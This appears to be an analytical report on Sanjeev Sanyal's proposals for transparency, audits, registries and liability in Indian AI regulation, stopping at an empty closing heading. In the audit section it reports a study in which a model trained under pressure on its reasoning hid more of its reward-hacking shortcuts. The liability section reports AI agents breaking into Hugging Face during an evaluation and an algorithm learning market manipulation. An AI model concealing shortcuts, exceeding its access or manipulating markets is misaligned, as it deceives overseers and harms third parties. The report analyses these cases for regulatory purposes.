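# Sanjeev Sanyal's proposals for AI transparency, accountability and a specialised regulator in India

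## The 2024 working paper and its comparison of AI with financial markets

Sanjeev Sanyal is an Indian economist and a member of the Economic Advisory Council to the Prime Minister (EAC-PM), which has no power to make rules. He was previously Principal Economic Adviser at the Ministry of Finance. In January 2024 he published a working paper, *A Complex Adaptive System Framework to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, with Pranav Sharma, a science-diplomacy consultant at the Indian National Science Academy, and Chirag Dudani, an assistant consultant at the council. They argued that India should treat AI roughly as governments treat stock markets, which nobody can forecast but an expert regulator can keep within bounds. They called for AI systems that outsiders can inspect, rules that settle in advance who is accountable when a system fails, and a specialist regulator that keeps national registries.

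The paper is not government policy. Under a disclaimer on its second page, the three authors are solely responsible for its contents, and neither the council nor the Government of India endorses the accuracy of its facts, figures or opinions.

### From complexity to rules

A complex adaptive system has many parts that interact and keep adjusting to one another, so nobody can predict the behaviour of the whole by studying the parts. Sanyal and colleagues give ant colonies, brains and cities as examples and argue that AI shares their key qualities. To illustrate this, they describe a facial recognition program and a second program that chooses its settings through billions of small adjustments. If the second program develops unexpectedly, the facial recognition program changes drastically.

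According to the paper, small changes in such a system can cascade into very large effects. An AI system that looks harmless today may therefore become dangerous later because its use, surroundings or abilities have changed, so officials cannot reliably sort AI systems into levels of risk before anyone uses them, a practice known as ex-ante risk classification. Under the paper's proposal, regulators would stop forecasting and instead set boundaries that systems may not cross, monitor how they behave, and decide in advance who is responsible for failures.

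Sanyal and colleagues used this reasoning to criticise all four national and regional approaches they surveyed. The United States relied on voluntary, unenforceable commitments from companies. Britain left AI to existing regulators, with vague principles that had no statutory force. China relied on closed-door bureaucratic control, without the feedback that would reveal errors. The European Union's AI Act sorted systems into four levels of risk, which assumes that someone can tell which level a system belongs to.

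The evidence for these objections is uneven. Against China, the authors cite the "likely lab-leak origin" of Covid-19, which remains unproven, and one of their three references for it is a *Science* article about studies that pointed to an animal market. The objection to the United States is now dated. In *Why the Hands-Off Approach to AI Regulation Is Ending*, Bhutia described governments abandoning that approach in 2026 and cited an order from President Trump on screening models before release.

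The objection to the EU's approach matters most because the rest of the framework depends on it. Sanyal later put it more bluntly in an interview that appears in The Mainstream's *AI Regulation System in the EU is bound to fail*, faulting the European system for requiring bureaucrats to say beforehand what is risky. Other critics share part of this complaint. Yadav, in *The Context and Future of the European Union A.I. Act 2024*, also found the law's categories rigid, though he considered it pioneering.

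But a risk level can still be useful when a system is unpredictable, even if it has to be provisional. The EU sorts systems largely by what people use them for, and a regulator can know that a program controls a power grid without knowing how the program will behave. Sanyal and colleagues partly accept this. They grant that the risk is obvious in a few cases, such as nuclear weapons, and they want human oversight for "high-risk applications". Their section on accountability also proposes sorting sectors and apps by risk level, which is hard to reconcile with their criticism of the EU's approach.

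As The Mainstream noted, the EU imposes no duties on most AI systems, such as spam filters. Sanyal and colleagues want partitions around every system regardless of its perceived risk, and propose no lighter documentation or audit requirements for lower-risk ones. This would also create a practical problem, because a regulator without risk levels would need another way to decide which systems to examine first.

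The premise is also compatible with forecasting. Engineering X's *Regulation fit for complexity* starts from a similar premise, that people navigate complex systems rather than control them, and its reviewers concluded that regulators need to get better at anticipating problems.

### The five principles

In place of risk levels, Sanyal and colleagues offer five principles:

1. **Guardrails and partitions.** Boundaries limit what an AI system may do, and walls between systems stop a failure in one from spreading to others, like firebreaks in a forest.
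2. **Manual overrides and authorisation chokepoints.** People can halt a system that behaves erratically, and several authorised people must agree before it takes a high-risk action.
3. **Transparency and explainability.** Developers open core algorithms to outside experts, publish standard factsheets and undergo regular audits.
4. **Distinct accountability.** The law settles beforehand who is liable for which failures, and developers and operators report incidents.
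5. **A specialist regulator.** An expert body with a broad mandate monitors AI systems and keeps the national registries.

The first two are mainly about how engineers build AI systems. The rest of this report covers transparency, accountability and the regulator, which are about institutions.

### What markets are supposed to prove

The framework would be easy to dismiss as a wish list if nobody had ever governed a complex adaptive system. Sanyal and colleagues answer that governments have done so for decades, in finance. Traders watch prices, news and one another, change their strategies, and so produce turbulence that no one planned. Regulators can't predict it, and they manage anyway. The paper matches their tools to its own proposals:

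| In financial markets | Proposed counterpart for AI |
|---|---|
| Audited accounts and regular disclosure | Explainability standards and audits of algorithms |
| Circuit breakers, which halt trading when an index crosses a threshold | Manual overrides and authorisation chokepoints |
| Margin requirements and exposure limits, which cap how much traders can stake | Guardrails and partitions |
| Personal liability of company directors | Liability of developers and operators |
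| The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) | A specialist AI regulator |

The authors concede in half a sentence that recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds a better version of itself and that version does the same, has no parallel in capital markets. Yet this kind of "runaway AI" is the first danger in their executive summary, and their introduction calls AI's ability to improve itself beyond human comprehension "the real problem". The comparison therefore offers no guidance on the hazard they put first. In 2024 a reader could treat that hazard as remote, and the authors may have done so, since the same summary describes their other concerns as "more substantiated". It is harder to set aside after Hindustan Times' *Heed Amodei and Altman, frame AI regulations now* (2026), which argued that AI has begun to build the next generation of AI, in a loop that the head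 of one AI company admits started inside his own firm. A market regulator can study one crash before the next because traders change little in between, but an AI regulator may not have time to study one failure before the systems change.

The other parallels hold to different degrees. Financial auditors check a company's books against contracts and bank statements, all of which people can read. A neural network has no equivalent records, and Sanyal and colleagues acknowledge that even developers struggle to explain these models. Markets are also an odd model for explainability, because their outcomes are hard to explain too. Kroszner compared AI's puzzling outputs with the innovations produced by the market's "invisible hand" in *Keynote address at London City Week*, a speech for the Bank of England. Securities law requires a company to disclose its finances, but doesn't require anyone to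 explain why its share price moved. The parallel is therefore a reasonable argument for requiring documents about how developers built and tested a system, but a weak argument for requiring reasons for each output.

The comparison with circuit breakers has a different problem, because circuit breakers are automatic. Trades pass through a central exchange, and trading stops when a single number, the index, crosses a set threshold. The paper names no comparable number for AI and relies mostly on people with the authority to intervene. Sanyal and colleagues thank Rahul Matthan, a partner at the law firm Trilegal, in the paper. In *CAS Regulations for AI*, a column in the newspaper Mint, Matthan doubted that people could keep up with the machines they would be overseeing. If he is right, an automatic shut-off, with people deciding when to restart, would be closer to a circuit breaker. Sanyal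 and colleagues do allow for prohibitions inside the algorithm itself, but only in a single line.

Matthan criticised partitions even more strongly. Developers have built AI in modules, and many products share the same lower layers. He thought it virtually impossible to add walls between systems now, except around things like weapons and power grids, where the systems would have to be built afresh. This interconnection also complicates the liability comparison, because the law can name the members of a company's board, but an AI product may pass a request through several firms' software before answering. Matthan did support the proposed regulator, provided it followed principles in line with India's democratic values.

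The authors describe insolvency law, one of the market tools in the paper, as the "ultimate override" for firms that can no longer survive, but they don't name an equivalent for AI.

### Sanyal's earlier case against risk weights

Sanyal and colleagues write that market oversight "has proven effective" through decades of turmoil. Sanyal had been much more critical of financial regulation in *Risk Vs Uncertainty*, a 2020 discussion paper for the finance ministry. The paper used the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, where people can attach meaningful probabilities to events, and uncertainty, where they can't. Sanyal complained that regulators kept using tools designed for risk to deal with uncertainty.

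His main example was the Basel norms, the international rules on how much capital banks must hold. Regulators give each type of asset a risk weight, and a bank's capital must come to at least a set share of its weighted assets:

capital ÷ (sum of each asset × its risk weight) ≥ 8%

Under the Basel III weights in Sanyal's paper, a 100-rupee loan to a company with the top credit rating has a weight of 20%, so it counts as 20 rupees and requires 1.6 rupees of capital. The same loan to a company rated BB counts in full and requires 8 rupees. A government's debt in its own currency has a weight of zero and requires no capital because it is assumed to carry no risk. The Greek debt crisis showed that assumption to be wrong.

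This is a form of ex-ante risk classification, and the later attack on the EU's AI Act applies recognisably the same argument to AI. In 2020 Sanyal made the argument with a restraint that had mostly gone by 2024. He granted that Basel III had left banks better capitalised. In the Indian Institute of Banking and Finance's R.K. Talwar lecture of November 2019, he had said he wasn't asking for its repeal, only pointing out its limits.

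The 2020 paper also reports that some Indian credit rating agencies kept firms at investment grade until a few days before those firms filed for bankruptcy, which suggests that outside assessors may also miss trouble in AI systems. SEBI responded with stricter disclosure rules from November 2018. The paper also found that as rules on banks tightened, lending moved to less regulated "shadow banks", whose assets worldwide grew from $28.3 trillion in 2010 to $50.9 trillion in 2018. Similarly, heavy duties on the AI companies a regulator can monitor might push activity towards those it can't. Most of this evidence concerns banks, which SEBI doesn't supervise, so it does little to weaken the case for a SEBI-like body, though it suggests that "proven effective" is an overstatement.

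Sanyal also worried that if every bank measures risk in the same way, one unforeseen shock can hit them all at once. He called the missing variety "genetic diversity". Rajan (2025), an economist writing about AI, made a similar point about jurisdictions, arguing that neither American nor European regulators get the balance right and that the world may do best if they keep taking different approaches. On that view, Europe's risk levels are worth having in at least one jurisdiction, even if Sanyal is right about their flaws.

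Sanyal's remedy in 2020 was a smaller set of simple rules backed by active supervision, in which officials monitor a sector and use judgement as events unfold. He also called for transparency, good corporate governance and "skin in the game", his phrase for making decision-makers face consequences when things go wrong. The AI paper includes all of these ideas but omits some of his cautions. He had warned that decision-makers who face too large a penalty become timid, and innovation suffers. He had also warned against burdening law-abiding firms with box-ticking, and the AI paper's long list of mandatory factsheets, audits and reports is open to that objection. He had insisted that no amount of planning can replace efficient recovery after a failure, but the AI paper contains little on recovery beyond investigating incidents.

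The same ideas appear in India's Economic Surveys, the finance ministry's annual reviews of the economy. The regulation chapter of the *Economic Survey 2020-21* (2021) recommends simple rules, open decisions and accountability fixed in advance, and lists Sanyal's discussion paper among its references. But the government's Chief Economic Adviser, Krishnamurthy V. Subramanian, prepared that survey, according to Asian Lite's *Economic Survey calls for simplifying regulations*, so the chapter is evidence only of Sanyal's influence. Sanyal contributed directly to the *Economic Survey 2021-22* (2022), signing its preface, which contrasts detailed advance planning with an "Agile" approach of feedback loops, real-time monitoring and flexible responses. He was writing about the pandemic, but the AI regulator he later proposed would work in much the same way.

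Sanyal applied the approach to AI in public in November 2023. In *How Best To Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, a newspaper article of 7 November, Sanyal and Dudani (2023) rejected advance risk assessment and recommended applying lessons from complex markets. On 23 November, he told a technology event that India needed an equivalent of SEBI for AI that would watch how the technology evolves "instead of wasting time predicting where it will go" (Business Standard, *Need Sebi-like regulatory model for artificial intelligence*). He compared overrides to circuit breakers, AI accountability to that of company boards, and explanations of AI to explanations of accounts. The comparison was already complete when the working paper added the foreign survey and the detail two months later.

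When asked that day how soon regulation would come, Sanyal said it would happen "reasonably fast". Nearly three years later, in October 2026, the minister Ashwini Vaishnaw said that the time had come to regulate AI. Business Today's *‘Time has come’* (2026) reported that the government would release a consultation paper.

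## Transparency: open algorithms, factsheets, audits and a national registry

Any Indian rule on transparency will have to settle what companies hand over, who gets to see it, and what happens to a company that refuses. Sanyal and colleagues describe the material itself in some detail. They are much vaguer about its readers, and they attach no penalty to a missing factsheet or a failed audit, although they mention fines when they describe financial markets. Their tools also differ in force:

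| Tool | What it would provide | Intended readers | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open licensing | Core algorithms under open-source licences | Outside experts | Encouraged |
| AI factsheets | Revision logs, data sources, training procedures, performance metrics, known limitations | Users | Mandatory |
| Audits | Checks on explainability and on how firms develop and run their systems | Not stated | Mandatory and periodic |
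| Live monitoring | Traces of a system's decisions in real time | The regulator, at least in part | Unclear |
| Disclosure of extreme outcomes | Reports from companies | Not stated | Mandatory |
| Algorithm registry | A central database of algorithms | The regulator | Unclear |

The factsheet is the most complete proposal. Every developer would use the same format, so readers could compare systems. But the authors want it to give users a "clear snapshot" and also to include revision logs, which record every change to the code. Few users could understand these logs, and many companies would consider them trade secrets. A short public sheet and a longer file for auditors would work better.

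The proposal for live monitoring is much less developed. The authors put it under a heading that starts with "Mandated", but they don't say who would run the tools. Later they give the regulator real-time tools of its own, with automatic alerts for possible breaches of a boundary. That would require a feed from every system the regulator watches, and the feed would probably include what users had typed. The authors don't discuss the cost or the privacy problem. They also don't define "extreme outcomes", so a company couldn't tell whether one dangerous answer from a chatbot counts.

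### Opening the algorithm

In their executive summary, Sanyal and colleagues list open licensing among the measures that are "crucial for accountability". In the body of the paper, they propose only to "promote" open-source licences and "encourage" common standards, so a company could keep its code secret without breaking any rule.

It is also unclear what a company willing to open its algorithms would publish. If a program applies fixed rules, its code shows how it decides. But Sanyal and his co-authors describe an AI model as the end product of an algorithm that has learned from data, and what a neural network has learned is stored in its weights, which can run to billions of numbers. An expert who has the training code but not the weights or the data can see how the model was trained but can't test it.

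Sanyal and his co-authors note that companies hide their models to protect intellectual property. Open licensing would address that secrecy, but developers would still have trouble explaining their own models.

Auditors also don't need an open licence if a company gives them private access. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, makes the case for this in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It argues that some safety information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so it shows outside evaluators what it won't show the public. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion, and private access has a drawback because the company chooses who gets in, whereas an open licence lets any researcher look. Still, if the purpose is to let experts check a system, compulsory access for auditors would achieve more than a licence that companies may decline to grant.

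### Can an audit enforce explainability?

Sanyal and colleagues want auditors to look for bias, privacy problems and security risks, starting with a cybersecurity evaluation. This is practical because security auditors already know how to check who can enter a system or tamper with its data, but a perfectly secure hiring program can still discriminate. Sanyal and colleagues also give an odd reason for starting there. They write that such audits show AI systems to be "carefully designed and managed digital constructs", which is hard to reconcile with a framework that treats those systems as too complex to predict.

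In their conclusion, they make a harder demand: "Regular mandated audits will have to enforce explainability." An auditor can make a company hand over its records, but not an explanation that nobody knows how to find. The rule would keep most deep learning off the market if read strictly, while a looser reading would reward companies for giving plausible explanations, whether or not they were true.

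In *CAS Regulations for AI*, Matthan objected that people who insist on transparency often give up performance. He wrote that AI can read radiology images far more accurately than humans, and he saw no reason to lose a better chance of detecting a fatal disease just because the algorithm couldn't be explained. He accepted that transparency might be worth the loss of performance where life and liberty are at stake. His own example seems to fall within that exception, since a missed tumour can be fatal, so a regulator couldn't use his test to decide which systems to exempt.

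The best reply to Matthan is that auditors can assess how a company built a system and how the system behaves without examining its inner workings. For a radiology program, they would check where the training images came from. They would then run the program on new images with confirmed diagnoses, compare its errors across hospitals, scanners and groups of patients, and repeat the tests after an update. None of this makes the program less accurate. Sanyal and colleagues' proposal allows for this approach because it includes process audits as well as explainability audits.

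This approach also has limits. Tests cover only the conditions that someone thought to test, and the authors themselves say the worst surprises come from outside those conditions. Good average results also wouldn't help a person who wants to know why a bank refused her loan. Fairness to individuals is a reason to require explanations for decisions like that, even if the decisions become somewhat less accurate, but that reason doesn't extend to every AI system.

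Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Evidence from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, suggests that auditors should be cautious about treating this reasoning as an explanation of the answer. Google's researchers analysed a small training run that also put pressure on the model's written reasoning. They looked for reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly.

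Over the run, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while mentions of them in its reasoning fell by 61%. The share of shortcuts the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at roughly the same rate, which suggests that pressure on the reasoning caused the decline.

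An explainability audit could create similar pressure. If passing depends on how good a model's stated reasons look, the company has a motive to train the model until they look good. Google didn't test that, and its run wasn't part of any production model. At the end, the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts, so auditors would lose useful evidence if they ignored written reasoning.

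### Audits in practice

Auditors learn the most when they work inside a company. In October 2026 Anthropic gave employee-like access to staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, and compared them to the examiners that supervisors place inside banks. According to Boero (2026), *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, the team has six members and the company can't veto what they publish. But it can require redactions.

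METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had taken place and whether its findings depended on them, but readers still have to take much of the argument on trust.

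An Indian law could improve on this by giving the regulator the full audit report and publishing a redacted version. Sanyal and colleagues want "public scrutiny" but don't say whether the public would see audit reports. They also set no rules on who pays for audits or how independent the auditors must be.

Anthropic invited its evaluators in, but New York City requires audits of software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. According to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, employers who use such a tool must publish an independent bias audit every year and tell candidates that they use it, or they may face civil penalties. Local Law 144 has been in effect since July 2023.

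In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported on New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144, which covers AI in hiring. His team reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, compared with the one found by the city agency, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) notes that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and faulted the agency's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its reviews. The agency accepted most of his recommendations, but lawyers, including Cunningham and Witt (2026), were still citing the enforcement gaps in August 2026.

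Part of the problem is the law's design. According to the Comptroller's summary, reprinted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the agency had particular trouble spotting breaches when employers didn't disclose their use of AI or post their audits. Officials who rely on what companies publish will mostly find faults in the companies that publish something. Indian factsheets and audits could easily have the same weakness unless the regulator has its own way of identifying which systems exist.

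### One database or two

A registry is supposed to provide that knowledge. In their summary, Sanyal and colleagues propose a national registry of algorithms for compliance and, separately, a repository of national algorithms for innovation. They also write that open national algorithms and training data would help innovators. By the time they reach the regulator's duties, the two have become one "centralized database" that serves both purposes. (Their registry of unforeseen events remains separate.)

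Merging the compliance registry with the repository for innovators is a mistake, because the two need opposite rules. The registry has to be complete, so the law must compel companies to join, and companies will want their entries kept confidential. Innovators can use the repository only if its contents are open, and it works well with voluntary contributions from universities, public bodies and firms. If one database serves both purposes, either companies will fear that the state is giving away their work or innovators will find little they can use.

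India already has a compliance registry for one kind of algorithm, under SEBI, the regulator Sanyal takes as his model. SEBI's circular of 4 February 2025, *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading*, covers programs that place trades for ordinary investors through a broker's API, which lets one program send instructions to another. The broker must get the stock exchange's permission for each algorithm, and the exchange issues a unique identifier that every order from the algorithm carries. Exchanges must test algorithms, monitor them, and be able to stop orders from any one of them with a "kill switch". Investors who write their own programs have to register them only if the programs send orders faster than a set rate.

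SEBI classes an algorithm as "white box" if users can see and reproduce its logic, and "black box" if they can't. The provider of a black box algorithm must register as a research analyst, a profession that SEBI regulates, and keep a detailed research report on the algorithm. The provider confirms to the exchange that the report exists but doesn't have to publish it. Guidance from India's National Stock Exchange (NSE, 2025) also requires providers to host their algorithms on the broker's server.

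SEBI permits algorithms that users can't understand and asks for records and a qualified provider instead of an explanation for each trade. This is close to the reply to Matthan and demands less than Sanyal and colleagues ask of AI. But SEBI's "black box" mainly refers to logic kept secret from the user, which the provider may understand fully and be able to write down. The developer of a large neural network could describe its data, design and test results but still couldn't write down its logic.

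SEBI also sorts some algorithms into categories in advance, an approach Sanyal and colleagues reject. Slower home-made programs don't have to be registered, certain types of algorithm get faster approval, and black-box providers have extra duties. The exchanges must also take steps to keep trading strategies confidential, such as using encrypted submissions and non-disclosure agreements. This is another reason not to combine a compliance registry with an open repository.

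SEBI can enforce its registry because every order passes through a broker and an exchange, and brokers must be able to detect algorithmic orders above the threshold, so an unregistered program has a fair chance of being caught. AI systems have no equivalent checkpoint. A company can run a model on its own computers without any official noticing, much as New York employers could use hiring software without telling the city.

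SEBI's rules also carry a concrete sanction. SEBI had planned to apply them from August 2025 but postponed them after brokers and vendors asked for more time. In a circular of 30 September, SEBI (2025) set dates for registering products and joining test sessions, and barred brokers who missed those dates from taking on new retail clients for this kind of trading. SEBI is an experienced regulator and the rules cover a narrow class of software, yet they did not apply to all brokers until 1 April 2026, more than four years after its first discussion paper.

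### Keeping an entry up to date

SEBI's rules require a provider who changes the logic of a black-box algorithm to register it again and write a new report. That requirement would be unworkable for AI, because developers can change how a model behaves by retraining it, rewriting its standing instructions or connecting it to new tools, and some do so every few weeks. Sanyal and colleagues don't list what an entry in the national registry would contain or say when a company must renew it.

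One workable design would give each model a single entry in the registry, with a dated list of versions, each linked to its factsheet and test results. The entry would also name the developer, the permitted uses and the date of the last audit. Companies would log every version, but only a significant change would require a new audit. Deciding what is significant is difficult under this framework, which is based on the idea that tiny changes can have enormous effects. The regulator could partly avoid this problem by requiring the same automatic tests on every version and ordering an audit when the results change, instead of guessing an update's importance from its size.

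China has the closest thing to a national AI registry. Generative AI products there need two filings, one for the algorithm and one for the generative service (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026, in *Cybersecurity 2026*). The requirement applies to tools that could sway public opinion or mobilise people. Briefly's *Thousands of Companies Are Driving China's AI Boom* reports that developers must show how they avoid 31 categories of risk, from discrimination to "violating core socialist values", before the central regulator gives final approval. Because the regulator can refuse approval, the process is closer to a licence than a record, and an Indian registry with a similar power could become a tool of censorship.

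The Chinese system offers a good answer to one of Matthan's worries, that many products share the same underlying models. A company that builds on a model already on file completes a simpler local registration, and its app must display the model's name and its filing or registration number. By 31 October 2026 China had 1,245 filed services and 955 registered applications, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The totals at the end of 2025 were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), so app registrations more than doubled in ten months. India could adopt this split between full filing and simpler registration without the censorship.

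In September and October 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China recorded 133 new filings and one change to an existing filing. Developers almost certainly altered more than one of the roughly 1,100 services already on file, so the registry probably reflects what companies have launched more accurately than what people are now using.

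## Accountability: who answers when an AI system fails

Sanyal and his co-authors want the law to specify, before an AI system harms anyone, who will pay for the harm. A registry can show an official which company built the system and which company runs it, but it doesn't settle which of them is liable.

### From liability protocols to an event registry

Sanyal and colleagues begin with liability protocols, legal rules that would divide duties among the developers who build AI systems, the operators who use them, and end-users. Every system would have built-in tools for tracing what it did, so that a malfunction leaves "a clear trail" to a person or organisation. After a failure, the company would file a report in a standard format and investigators would look for the cause. The regulator would then learn from these failures through a national registry of unforeseen events.

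The authors don't define an end-user. In a bank that uses AI to assess loans, it could be the loan officer who reads the score or the customer who applies. They also want firms to manage liability locally, within each layer of the technology, which seems to mean that a cloud provider, a model developer and an app maker each answer for their own part. That works when one part is broken. But the framework is based on the idea that parts which work properly on their own can still fail in combination, and the authors don't say who is liable when that happens.

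The reporting duty covers "any system aberrations or failures". A busy chatbot may give thousands of odd answers a day, so companies would need a threshold for reporting, which the authors don't give. Reporting also conflicts with liability, because a company that expects to pay for a failure has a reason not to report it. Aviation eases this conflict by separating investigations into the causes of accidents from decisions about blame. The authors put reporting and liability under one principle without discussing the conflict.

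The proposals don't include using the event registry to warn other companies. If one bank finds a fault in a credit model, the other banks using that model need to hear about it quickly.

India has a partial precedent for the proposed registry. Malik (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Governance*, notes that since 2019 SEBI has made brokers, exchanges and mutual funds file quarterly reports on their AI use, even if they have none. Those reports mainly cover which tools firms use, whereas the registry would record what went wrong.

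### Tokens and clean rooms

One paragraph of the accountability principle reads as if it came from another document. It proposes authentication tokens, digital credentials showing who someone is and what they may access, to make citizens' dealings with apps traceable. It also proposes "complex adaptive system models", which would use sectors and apps sorted by risk level to keep the wider ecosystem safe, and a "Confidential Clean Room" to help check AI models for biased data.

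Sanyal and colleagues name no source for these ideas. They probably come from India's framework for sharing personal data with consent, which NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, set out in its draft *Data Empowerment And Protection Architecture* (2020), or DEPA. The draft credits iSPIRT, a volunteer-run technology think tank, with preparing it. iSPIRT later extended DEPA to training AI models. Sundaram, Vaswani and colleagues, in *Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture*, date this extension to 2023, just before the working paper.

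iSPIRT's volunteers explained the extension in a series of posts that includes *Open House on DPI for AI #4*. They combined clean rooms, complex adaptive system models and risk categories, much as the working paper does. They took the risk categories partly from the EU's AI Act, so that Indian models would fit international standards. If Sanyal and colleagues borrowed the passage, this would explain why their accountability section relies on a method they reject elsewhere. The volunteers also called the complex adaptive system models "still in their infancy", while the working paper treats them as a working safeguard.

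Clean rooms, by contrast, already exist. iSPIRT's *DEPA Private Inferencing* describes one as a sealed computing environment protected by hardware. One company sends in encrypted data, and another supplies the model to process it. The environment must prove that it is running approved code before a separate service releases the decryption key. Only the result comes out, in a format fixed beforehand. In the first live use, a bank ran more than two million checks in two weeks to see whether a financial technology firm's customers already had accounts at the bank.

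In a dispute, this technology could help prove which code ran and that nobody misused the data, but it couldn't show that a decision was right. The model also keeps nothing after processing the data. That is good for privacy, but a bank that wanted to reconstruct why the model refused a customer would have to store her details elsewhere.

### Skin in the game

The case for "skin in the game" follows from the authors' rejection of forecasting. Officials who can't predict failures can't list the right precautions. Developers and operators know their systems better, and they have a reason to use that knowledge if they must pay for the harm their systems cause.

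Sanyal was still making this argument in June 2026, at the India Global Innovation Connect conference in New Delhi. *India’s AI Strategy* (2026), from the news agency ANI, quotes him as saying that what works is "clear accountability, identifiable actors who bear the consequences of failure". He added that AI would eventually need a global governance architecture comparable to SWIFT or the IMF in finance. SWIFT carries payment messages between banks and the IMF lends to governments, so neither offers much of a model for compensating victims. An Indian customer with a claim against a foreign developer would need something closer to an agreement between courts.

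The argument is weaker when nobody can foresee a particular harm, because the prospect of paying for it doesn't show a company which precaution to take. Liability can still encourage general precautions, such as testing more widely, releasing a product to a few customers first, or not selling it at all. But a company can't lose more than it owns, so liability is less of a deterrent when the possible damage far exceeds that, as it would with the runaway AI the authors put first.

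Liability also depends on what a victim must prove. Under fault-based liability, she must show that the company was careless, which usually depends on whether it should have foreseen the harm. Under strict liability, the company pays for harm its system caused, however careful it was. Sanyal and colleagues don't choose between the two, although their premise that AI is unpredictable would let every defendant under a fault-based rule argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm. They write that those who create AI tools "will not be let off easily for supposed unintended consequences", which leans towards strict liability but isn't a rule a court could apply.

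Malik cites an example of such a consequence from a 2026 study by the Dutch financial markets regulator. A trading algorithm rewarded for profitable trades may learn to place orders and cancel them before they are filled, because the orders move prices in its favour. This is market manipulation, even though nobody programmed the algorithm to do it. The regulator concluded that the firm remains fully responsible.

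California is now testing liability for unintended conduct in court. The state has sued OpenAI over a break-in by the company's agents at the AI platform Hugging Face during a security evaluation, according to the Los Angeles Times report *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026). The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, so the case may depend on how much a developer has to foresee.

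### A credit model that refuses the wrong people

An invented example shows how much the choice of rule matters. A bank buys a credit model that has a 20% chance of misreading irregular incomes. If it does misread them, the bank will refuse 1,000 creditworthy people, such as delivery riders, over a year, and each will pay another lender ₹20,000 more for the same loan. Their total loss would be ₹20 million, so the expected loss is ₹4 million.

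The developer can spend ₹0.6 million testing the model on people with irregular incomes, which cuts the chance of the fault to 10%. The bank can spend ₹0.3 million having staff review a sample of refusals, which would expose the fault after six months and halve the damage to ₹10 million. If both act, the expected loss falls to 10% of ₹10 million, or ₹1 million. Adding the ₹0.9 million spent on precautions brings the total cost to ₹1.9 million, the lowest of the available options.

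Under fault-based liability, riders must prove that a company was careless, which is hard because they see only a refusal. If one victim in twenty can prove it, the expected payout is at most ₹0.2 million, less than either precaution costs, so neither company takes precautions and the riders bear nearly all of the loss. If courts could easily spot carelessness, both companies would take precautions to avoid paying.

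If the bank is strictly liable, reviewing refusals saves it at least ₹1 million in expected compensation, so it spends the ₹0.3 million on reviews. The developer owes the riders nothing, so it has no reason of its own to test. The bank could pay for the testing and still save money, but only if it can check that the developer did the work. If the developer alone were liable, it would have a reason to test, but the bank would have no reason to review refusals.

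Suppose the bank and the developer share strict liability, and each pays half of the loss. The bank still reviews refusals. With those reviews in place, testing would reduce the expected loss by ₹1 million. The developer would save only ₹0.5 million of that, less than the ₹0.6 million cost of testing, so it doesn't test. If its share rises to 65%, it saves ₹0.65 million and does test. Reviewing refusals still saves the bank ₹0.35 million at its 35% share, just enough to justify the reviews.

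| Rule | Developer tests | Bank reviews refusals | Expected loss plus precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-based, one victim in twenty can prove it | No | No | ₹4.0 million |
| Strict, bank pays, can't verify testing | No | Yes | ₹2.3 million |
| Strict, bank pays, buys verified testing | Yes | Yes | ₹1.9 million |
| Shared equally | No | Yes | ₹2.3 million |
| Shared, 65% on the developer | Yes | Yes | ₹1.9 million |

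The results depend on the numbers, but the shares clearly affect how much care each company takes. Sanyal and colleagues don't propose any shares, and they don't mention insurance or caps on compensation.

Under strict liability, too, a rider would have to prove that her own refusal was wrong. The bank may have refused 5,000 people that year, most of them for good reason, and she can't tell whether she is one of the 1,000 it refused wrongly. If the bank has kept the old version of the model and the data it used, an expert could correct the fault, rescore all 5,000 and find those who were wrongly refused. Factsheets and audit reports could help show that the developer knew of the weakness. Sanyal and colleagues ask for traceability but don't say which records companies must keep, or for how long. A law could strengthen the requirement by letting courts presume that a refusal was wrong if the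 bank can't produce the records.

### The effect on small developers

The usual objection to strict liability is that it deters small developers. A large company could pay ₹20 million and stay in business, whereas a start-up might close, and founders who expect that may never enter the market. More banks would then depend on the same few suppliers, which Malik says SEBI and international bodies already regard as a risk to whole markets. Sanyal's own warning in 2020 that large penalties make decision-makers timid supports the objection.

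But if the start-up is exempt, the delivery riders bear the loss and in effect subsidise the company that harmed them. Strict liability may also suit newcomers better than needing approval before they sell anything, because a developer pays compensation only after a failure but pays for certification even if its product is harmless. iSPIRT's volunteers complained that certification puts heavy costs on new innovators, and compared them to drug companies that stall during clinical trials.

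I think the better version of the objection concerns companies that can't pay.

If the developer alone is liable and owns only ₹5 million, testing costs it ₹0.6 million but saves it only ₹0.5 million in expected compensation, so it skips the test and the riders go mostly uncompensated. Compulsory insurance would ensure that the riders are compensated, and insurers who charge less for well-tested models would give the developer more reason to test. Alternatively, the bank could compensate everyone and recover a capped share from the developer.

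### What Indian law already provides

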